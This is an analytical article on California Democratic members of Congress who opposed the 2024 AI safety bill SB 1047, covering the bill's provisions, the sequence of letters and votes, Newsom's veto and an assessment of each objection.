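# Congressional Democrats' intervention against California's SB 1047

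## The bill and the letters of August 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies developing the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. In August 2024, as the bill neared its final votes in the state legislature, nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed it. Eight of them asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

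Congressional Democrats intervened through three letters, two press statements, and private approaches to state officials. The eight who wrote to Newsom acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for federal lawmakers to intervene this way, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology.

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and the outside groups that formally back it are called its sponsors. The sponsors of SB 1047 included Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

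### What the bill required

The text that reached Newsom's desk, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, an AI model would have been covered only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. No model had yet crossed the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation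 to regulate large AI models*.

The bill also covered a narrow set of harms. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable severity. It did not hold developers responsible for harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

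Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would switch the model off. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and put senior staff in charge of following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

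Before starting to train a model, a developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which opponents called a "kill switch". A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model itself and any modified copies, but only models and copies that the developer controlled. This limit matters most for open-weight models (the members wrote "open source" in their letters), whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. The original developer had no duty to be able to shut down a copy running on a stranger's machine.

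Responsibility for modified copies is harder to determine. The bill held the original developer responsible for certain "derivatives" of a covered model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition also included a copy fine-tuned with computing power below the threshold but at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a cheaply fine-tuned copy as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original. This gap may have been a drafting error, but it concerns one of the points the two sides argued over most.

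Several provisions would have let outsiders see what a developer was doing. The bill required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. It also required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill protected employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks, from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, including concerns about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

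The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, court orders and fines. The largest fines were for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, these fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that barely qualified under the bill, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

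The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. A consortium would have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for research. The CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a later budget, and even then it would have required only a plan for the cluster.

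Amendments adopted in mid-August dropped a proposed new state agency and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also reduced the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law. Other changes narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred and removed the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, had suggested several of the changes, the Chronicle reported in Government Technology.

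### Why the governor mattered

A California bill must pass both houses of the legislature. SB 1047 began in the Senate, which approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It then went through the Assembly's policy committees and on to the Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state. Because the Assembly amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again to accept the changes. The governor could then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The legislature had until 31 August to pass bills, and Newsom had until 30 September to act on them.

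The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists the 27-vote requirement beside the bills that Newsom vetoed that year. California's legislators have not overridden a veto since 1979, even in years when one party held more than two thirds of both houses. Newsom was therefore the best hope for opponents of a bill that had left the Senate with a single vote against it. He generally took no position on pending bills, so he was at least publicly undecided, and he was easier to reach than a majority of the 80 Assembly members.

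Members of Congress cannot vote on or amend a state bill, and neither state legislators nor the governor need consult them. Congress as a whole can preempt, or override, state law by passing a federal law, and SB 1047 expressly gave way to any such law. A letter from eight representatives has no legal force, so any influence it has comes from who signed it.

### The nine members

Lofgren and Eshoo named all eight signatories of the veto request in a footnote to a later letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, did not sign the request and issued her own statement. The table gives the nine members' districts and main posts in August 2024.

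| Member | District | Committee posts |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren | 18th, San Jose | Science, Space and Technology (ranking member); Judiciary |
| Anna Eshoo | 16th, Palo Alto | Energy and Commerce; House AI task force |
| Ro Khanna | 17th, Santa Clara | Armed Services; Oversight |
| Scott Peters | 50th, San Diego | Energy and Commerce; Budget |
| Tony Cárdenas | 29th, San Fernando Valley | Energy and Commerce |
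| Ami Bera | 6th, Sacramento area | Foreign Affairs; Intelligence; House AI task force |
| Nanette Barragán | 44th, southern Los Angeles County | Energy and Commerce |
| Lou Correa | 46th, Santa Ana and Anaheim | Judiciary; Homeland Security |
| Nancy Pelosi | 11th, San Francisco | None (Speaker emerita) |

A ranking member is a committee's senior minority-party member, and Democrats were in the minority in the House in 2024. Lofgren's post gave her the strongest claim to speak on AI, since the Science Committee has jurisdiction over it. She was the only one of the eight signatories who sat on that committee at the time, although the Chronicle described the signatories as members of it. Eshoo had served on it earlier. Four of the eight sat on Energy and Commerce, which also handles technology legislation, while Khanna, Bera and Correa sat on other committees.

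Democrats held 40 of California's 52 House seats that August. Nine of the 40 intervened against the bill, and eight of those nine asked for a veto. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented neighboring districts in Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represented San Francisco, but the other five came from Sacramento and Southern California. The remaining 31 Democrats, including Ted Lieu of Los Angeles, the Democratic co-chair of the House AI task force, signed none of the letters or statements.

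### From the first letter to the veto

The dates matter because the bill changed while the members were writing about it. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB1047* (2024), shows that on 7 August the current text was the 3 July version and the Assembly Appropriations Committee was due to hear the bill that morning.

Lofgren wrote to Wiener about the July text of SB 1047 the same day, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but was doing so because this one had moved faster than she expected. She urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, mainly because she thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support it. She endorsed CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and she did not ask for a veto.

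Wiener answered on 11 August. In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he offered to discuss the bill with Lofgren at any time and said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He also disputed that the bill had moved quickly. He said he had published a detailed outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill six months before writing, and that it had since passed four policy committees, one fiscal committee and one floor vote. His chronology was right, though Lofgren may only have meant that she had not expected the bill to get so far. He too was describing the July version of the bill.

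Khanna followed on 13 August with a press release rather than a letter to anyone in Sacramento. A footnote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom opposing the bill gives the date. According to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna's main complaint was that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with the legitimate concerns about AI. His statement appeared two days before the committee amended the bill, so it also addressed the July text.

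On Thursday 15 August, eight members sent Newsom the letter asking for a veto, and the Appropriations Committee approved the bill with the amendments described above. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the letter had gone out before the committee acted. The eight were therefore asking the governor to reject a bill that the legislature had not yet passed, in a version that the committee replaced the same day. Many of their objections also applied to the amended version, but the letter, the best-known document of the intervention, did not assess the bill that Newsom eventually vetoed.

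On 16 August, Pelosi issued a statement calling the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed, relying in part on objections that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had already made. It is not entirely clear which version of the bill she was opposing. The committee had adopted its amendments and Wiener had announced them, but only in outline, and the legislature did not print the full amended text until Monday 19 August.

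On that Monday Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, and copied Newsom. Their letter is the only one of the members' five documents that clearly deals with the amended bill. They acknowledged "great improvements", particularly praised the new public reporting requirements, and attached a memo by the Science Committee's Democratic staff about the amendments. They still concluded that the legislature should not approve the bill, because the changes left its basic design in place. They wrote that the Assembly committee had acted "yesterday", although four days had passed, which suggests that they drafted at least part of the letter on the Friday, before the new text was in print.

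Encode Justice replied to all nine members the week after Pelosi's statement. In an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, asked them to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. He defended the bill as amended, including the "reasonable care" standard, so he and the eight members were at some points discussing different versions of it.

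The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, after the last of the members' letters, and passed it on 28 August. The final count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is 48 to 16, with seven Democrats voting against the bill and two Republicans voting for it. Rivas, to whom Lofgren and Eshoo had appealed nine days earlier, voted for it. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave different counts, 41 to 16 in its text and 41 to 9 in a photo caption, and Senator Scott Wiener announced 49 to 15. Assembly members may add or change votes after the roll call as long as the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences.

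The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, according to the final record. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, gave the vote as 29 to 9. Only one senator had voted no in May. Thirty votes were still enough to override a veto in the Senate, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the number needed there.

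Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how they were used. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) described the bill's critics as an eclectic mix, which included the eight members, Google and Mozilla. Lofgren commended the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them. Pelosi also thanked Newsom publicly that day, presenting the veto as a win for small entrepreneurs and academic researchers over big technology companies.

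## The members' objections to the bill and the sponsors' answers

Lofgren made most of the members' arguments. Her 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, contains five of the six objections discussed below. The eight-member letter of 15 August reused some of her wording and added the sixth objection, about physical controls on weapons. Khanna's and Pelosi's statements were shorter and more general. Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces most of Pelosi's statement, in which she referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned against the bill.

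The bill changed during the exchange, so it is fairer to compare each objection with the version current when it was made. For Lofgren's first letter, Khanna's statement and the eight-member letter, that is the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### Immature tests and missing guidance

Lofgren objected that the bill would require companies to test for dangers that nobody knew how to test for. She wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind it were "significantly underdeveloped", and that no standardized evaluation would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She also said that the bill required firms to adhere to guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes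 technical standards, and that this guidance did not yet exist.

Lofgren's claim about the text was wrong. The July version required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies, not to follow it. Gandhi made this correction, but he overstated NIST's progress when he said it had released guidance in July 2024. It had released only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. NIST released a second draft in January 2025, so the guidance was still not final five months after Lofgren complained of its absence.

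Guidance could also have affected a company's liability in a way that Lofgren did not mention. The July text required a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue standards that could include more specific requirements under the developers' duties. The division would also have drafted model jury instructions and would have had to consider how to incorporate its own regulations into them. A company might reasonably have worried about being sued under standards that did not yet exist. The August amendments removed the division from the bill.

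Lofgren's broader point is stronger than her reading of the text. The bill required developers to name, before training a model, the tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The July text added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone in 2024 could have said before training which results would show that a model was safe enough.

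The sponsors conceded part of this objection. Writing for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative and that developers might be unable to specify tests upfront. The amended bill still required a testing procedure before training, but developers had to record the specific tests and results only before release. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" also addressed the objection. Reasonable care is what a careful developer would do with the knowledge available, so immature science reduces what a company must do and does not make compliance impossible. Under the final text, judging a developer's care also involved comparing its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

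Wiener and Gandhi argued that the large developers had already promised to do this kind of testing, in voluntary commitments to the White House and, Wiener added, in Seoul. That answers the claim that companies could not comply, but it does less to show that compliance would have achieved much, since a company can run every available test and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate.

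Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the point on 19 August, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and noting that researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions. They cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues as having debunked reports of "emergent" abilities in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score tests, and that smoother measures show steadier progress. This does not help the members' case, because if the researchers are right, dangerous abilities should be somewhat easier to predict, which makes testing more promising.

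Developers' later actions partly support each side. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for serious danger. OpenAI took similar precautions over biology with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. As the members had warned, the tests did not settle whether the models could enable serious harm. Both companies still used the tests to decide on precautions, which is roughly what a duty of reasonable care would have required.

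In 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models. An analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The legislature has also approved SB 813, which would set up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks, according to *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The bill suggests that the framework Lofgren found missing in 2024 did not yet exist.

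### Speculative catastrophes and present harms

Lofgren wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms AI was already causing. She listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and the displacement of workers. The eight-member letter, as quoted by Roll Call, repeated most of her sentence about existential risks but added "extreme misuse scenarios". In a statement that Opportunity Now reproduced, Khanna proposed starting instead with clear labels on AI-generated products, followed by stronger privacy rules and serious antitrust provisions.

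"Existential" was the wrong word for this bill. Its definition of critical harm did not require a threat to humanity's survival, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage would have qualified. Wiener made this point on 11 August, writing that whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill was about new pathogens and attacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks. The eight members, who wrote four days later, may have taken his correction into account, since their phrase "extreme misuse scenarios" describes the bill much better.

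The description of the risks as "hypothetical" was easier to defend in August 2024, since no AI model had caused such a catastrophe. Wiener relied on press reports about tests of AI models' knowledge of biological weapons, including one in which an expert said the tools had become "quite good" within a year. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Gandhi went further and wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. He added that researchers had modified OpenAI's GPT-4 into a system capable of rudimentary web hacking.

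Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm, but the sponsors offered evidence of what models could do. Evidence of harm would come too late for a law meant to prevent mass casualties. But evidence that a model can explain something dangerous does not show how much it adds to what a determined person could find without it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, in the paper Lofgren cited, concluded that existing research was too thin to measure this added, or "marginal," risk from open models. Their conclusion supports her statement that there was little scientific evidence, but it does not support treating the risk as small.

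The bill's drafters had tried to limit it to marginal risk. The July text excluded harm from information publicly accessible elsewhere, and the final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin said the final version would still cover, for example, a model that combined obscure virology papers, as an expert might, into instructions for making and releasing a bioweapon.

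After Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 decisions, "hypothetical" looks like a poor description of the biological risk. The companies did not show that their models could help someone kill large numbers of people, but they thought this likely enough to pay for safeguards and accept some inconvenience to users. Neither decision shows how likely a catastrophe is.

The members' complaint about neglected harms is weaker, because they treated one bill as the state's whole AI policy. Wiener explained that Congress often combines proposals on a topic into a single package, while California's legislature usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, discrimination by automated systems and the labeling of synthetic content, and said about 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were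 still under consideration. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and said it should not be the only AI law.

Roll Call reported that Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills that year, including measures on deepfakes and on labeling, which was Khanna's first priority. The legislature did not cover everything on Lofgren's list. AB 2930, the discrimination bill Wiener cited, failed that year, and none of his nine examples dealt with jobs or the environment. But these gaps would count against SB 1047 only if it had crowded out the other bills, and Lofgren did not argue that it had.

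Both sides also appealed to eminent scientists. Gandhi named Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, who supported the bill, and Pelosi named Li, who opposed it. Legislators who wanted to defer to experts would have had to choose between them. Gandhi also cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill, though few of those voters probably had a view on how well anyone can test a model for dangerous abilities.

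### Liability for open-weight models

Small companies can build on advanced AI models largely because some big companies give theirs away. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would lead developers to stop releasing their models' weights by "holding the original developer of a model liable" for what other people did with it. The eight members wrote that developers could not completely control what users did with their products, and that certifying outcomes could be impossible without intruding on users' privacy. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill was like forbidding people to produce raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them.

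Wiener answered this objection least well. He wrote that he had made several substantial changes for the open-source community and that the bill applied only to the largest models, but he did not discuss responsibility for what others did with a released model. Gandhi wrote that if another company spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, that company became responsible for its safety instead of the original developer. The July text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, so the eight members could not have taken that threshold into account.

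Lofgren was right that the original developer's duties extended to other people's modifications. Under the July text, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The derivatives included any copy someone else fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations.

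Lofgren's phrase "misusing their technology" would include a fraudster who writes scam emails with an open-weight model. SB 1047 would not have made the developer liable for that, because the harm had to be catastrophic and the developer had to have failed in one of its own duties. The bill also would not have covered the open-weight models available at the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by the company's figures, well below the 10^26 needed for a covered model.

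The main difficulty concerned future models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights loses these controls, and anyone with modest resources can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous questions. If a model could materially help someone build a biological weapon, its developer might meet its duty by adding good safeguards and releasing the model as a paid service, but probably could not publish the weights.

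If a model plainly lacked such abilities, the two companies would have been in much the same position. But tests might not show whether it lacked them, and a cautious lawyer would then advise against publishing the weights. Lofgren did not connect this objection with her first, but together they make a stronger case than either does alone.

This would have been a fault in the bill only if the public is better off when companies publish such models. Lofgren allowed that the risks might justify the precaution but said that current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them "at this time". The report supported her position well in 2024, but its advice was explicitly provisional, and SB 1047 was aimed at models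 that nobody had yet built.

The August amendments limited the original developer's liability. Under them, harm could count as critical harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin explained that a developer would not be liable if a malicious actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary of the amended bill, said judges would likely ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

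Lofgren and Eshoo argued more carefully after these changes. They wrote that the bill would "create incentives" for developers to keep highly capable models closed, which is accurate. They added that this would strengthen large companies, because small ones depend on open models to compete. They also warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators to protect their own power. They therefore said legislators should look for ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements. This is in some tension with Khanna's complaint, six days earlier, that the bill would punish small businesses. The sponsors' main answer to Khanna was to exempt small companies, and Lofgren and Eshoo now saw a danger in that exemption.

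### The shutdown requirement

Lofgren said the bill would make developers add "kill switches" that could turn off their AI systems at any time. She thought this would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and that the bill was "clear" about this. He was probably right about the duty, but the July text was not clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The words about control appeared only after the third item. Someone who read the second item alone could reasonably conclude that a developer had to be able to stop its model wherever it was running.

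The bill's definition of a derivative supports the opposite reading. It included unmodified copies of a covered model, even those downloaded by strangers, and the developer had to be able to stop a derivative only if the developer controlled it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had interpreted the same wording this way in an earlier version of the bill. Its analysis, which was available to Lofgren before she wrote, stated that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

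In August the legislature added the missing words, and the final text referred to "a covered model controlled by a developer". It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. After that the objection had no basis in the text for downloaded models, and Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat it on 19 August. Other opponents kept raising it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, listed the scope of the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented.

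For models that stay on the developer's own servers, Lofgren described the shutdown requirement correctly but was probably wrong about its effect. Companies such as OpenAI could already cut off any customer who reached their models over the internet, and thousands of businesses had built products on those models anyway. Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would have added little to that power. It might have made shutdowns slightly more likely, since developers would also have had to write down when they would order one.

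One shutdown provision applied to companies other than developers, though neither Lofgren nor Wiener mentioned it. When a customer used enough rented computing power to train a covered model, the company renting it out had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. Entrepreneurs worried that someone else could shut down their models had more reason to worry about this provision than about the one in Lofgren's letter, though very few rent computing power on that scale.

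### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train a model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. The model exceeds both thresholds, so it is a covered model. A second company downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for $4 million. Later it starts over from the original weights and spends $12 million fine-tuning them.

However, the bill counted operations as well as dollars. The first company paid $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that price, $4 million buys 4 × 10^24 operations and $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25, both well below the 3 × 10^25 needed to turn a fine-tuned copy into a new covered model. Reaching that threshold would cost $30 million. The $12 million project would reach it only if the price fell to 40 cents per 10^18 operations. The price could easily fall that far over a few years, and the final text used the market price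 at the start of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning by the second company | Operations | Responsible under the July text | Responsible under the final text | Who must be able to shut down the second company's copy (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million at $1 per 10^18 operations | 4 × 10^24 | Original developer | Original developer, as the sponsors read it; unclear from the wording | Nobody |
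| $12 million at $1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Original developer | Original developer | Nobody |
| $12 million at just under 40 cents | Slightly over 3 × 10^25 | Second company | Second company | Second company |

Gandhi told the members that responsibility would pass to the second company once it had spent more than $10 million. He left out a second condition, that the company must also have used 3 × 10^25 operations. The section-by-section summary and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* both give the two thresholds. In the middle row, the original developer would still be responsible for a copy on which a stranger had spent $12 million, because that sum buys too few operations at the price in this example. Lofgren's worry about other people's modifications was therefore better founded than Gandhi's answer suggests.

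The first row falls into the drafting gap described in the previous section. Taken literally, the final text made the original developer responsible for the $12 million copy but not the $4 million one. This makes little sense, since misusers are most likely to make cheap modifications. The section-by-section summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which would include the cheap copy.

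The original developer would have had to consider the $4 million copy even under the literal reading. Before training, it would have had to describe how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning cost. If the copy helped cause a catastrophe, the attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled it. The second company would have had no duties as a developer in the first two rows.

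The developers in the first two rows would not have had to be able to shut down the second company's copy, so they could have been responsible for a dangerous copy that they had no way to stop. Their only real protection would have been the testing they did before releasing the weights.

### Companies leaving California

Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The eight members used the same sentence in their letter to Newsom, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes in part. As evidence, Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release in Europe its advanced multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. She blamed Europe's precautionary rules for that decision.

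Wiener replied that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were located. The bill did not say this explicitly, but its definition of a developer did not mention location, so a company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would have had the same duties. He added that opponents had made similar predictions about the state's data privacy law and had been wrong. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that Silicon Valley would not go away because of reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden.

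If a company could escape the bill only by giving up its business in California, a company that found the bill intolerable would have had to do so. Gandhi thought this would not be sensible, because California would be the world's fifth-largest economy if it were a country. Meta's decision to withhold models from the European Union is a fair objection to his view, because the EU's economy is several times larger. Still, Meta withheld only one group of models and did not leave Europe, and its headquarters are in California.

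California would also have had difficulty keeping out an open-weight model. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves pointed out on 19 August that models published elsewhere would be available in the state through the internet. By then they had dropped the European example and were worried mainly that open-source development would move to another jurisdiction. That is more plausible than their prediction that large companies would leave, since a small group of researchers can move more easily than Google, but Lofgren and Eshoo offered no evidence for it.

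Newsom's veto meant that nobody could test these predictions directly. The closest test is SB 53, which came out of a working group he set up after the veto (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California after it became law. This is weak evidence against the members' prediction, because SB 53 is a lighter law than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a risky model or require them to be able to shut one down.

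### Physical controls on weapons

Eight members argued in their joint letter that, to stop people from using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the country should rely on federal rules for the physical tools that such weapons require. Lofgren's first letter had not mentioned physical controls, but she and Eshoo restated the argument four days after the joint letter. Someone who wants to make a virus needs its genetic material as well as instructions. A rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers works the same way whether the instructions came from a California model, a foreign one or a textbook. SB 1047 could not have regulated a foreign developer that did no business in the state.

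The sponsors never properly answered this. Wiener had written his reply before the members raised the point, and Gandhi did not discuss it.

There were good answers to this objection. Physical controls do nothing to prevent cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and which the bill treated as a separate kind of critical harm. A state can also ask developers to test their models while the federal government regulates DNA suppliers, and each measure would catch some people the other missed.

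Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats. This was too optimistic for DNA. In June 2026, California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) was still considering a bill to ban making or selling benchtop DNA synthesizers in the state unless their manufacturers followed federal screening guidance. The bill would have been unnecessary if the guidance had already bound those companies. It also shows that a state can legislate on physical controls itself, although Lofgren and Eshoo had treated them as a federal task.

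The members' other objection, that California could not stop people in another state from publishing dangerous derivatives, was only partly right. The bill required the original developer to address the risk before releasing the model, wherever the company was based, as long as California could apply its law to it. If the developer did this properly, the models that people in other states could modify would have been less dangerous. The objection is strong only for models from developers to whom California could not apply its law.

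### What the members supported

Like Lofgren's first letter, the eight-member letter endorsed parts of the bill, including CalCompute. According to Chris MacKenzie in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote after the veto to Pelosi and the members who had requested it, urging them to take up in Congress the parts of the bill they had praised.

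On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo also pointed out that nobody had said how the state would pay for CalCompute. They thought the whistleblower protections were especially timely because of recent reports that OpenAI had illegally stopped its staff from airing safety concerns. They praised the public reporting rules because they would reveal more about the models and "their true risks". Under the July text, the protocols and audit reports would have gone to the Frontier Model Division.

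Curiously, this did not soften their main objection. If the science of AI safety was as immature as they said, requiring developers to publish their protocols and audits, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests, was one of the better ways to improve it. They could have asked the Assembly to keep the reporting rules and remove the rest, but they opposed the bill as a whole.

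Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed the bill's basic design, under which a developer had to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and could be sued if it judged carelessly. They thought there was no sound evidence on which to base such a duty. They feared that it would discourage open development and cause the United States to lose its lead over China, and they believed that the subject should be left to the federal government anyway. They referred Rivas to their staff's memo for the effect of the amendments, but the memo is missing from the copy of the letter that the committee's Democrats posted. In the letter itself, they do not explain why "reasonable care", the $10 million threshold or the narrower rule on causation was not enough.

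SB 53 later put into law much of what they had praised. It protects whistleblowers and provides for a CalCompute plan, and it also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

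## Whether the rules belonged to Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo thought the subject of SB 1047 belonged to the federal government. This was one objection that Wiener could not have resolved by amending the bill. They gave their work on AI in Congress as their reason for speaking up.

### The reasons the members gave

In her August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that she felt "an obligation to provide input" as ranking member of the committee with jurisdiction over AI. That obligation is a better explanation for the letter than for its timing. It would also have applied in May, when the state Senate approved the bill and a call to Wiener could have changed the text with less trouble. But many state bills die before a final vote, so it was not strange to wait until this one looked likely to pass.

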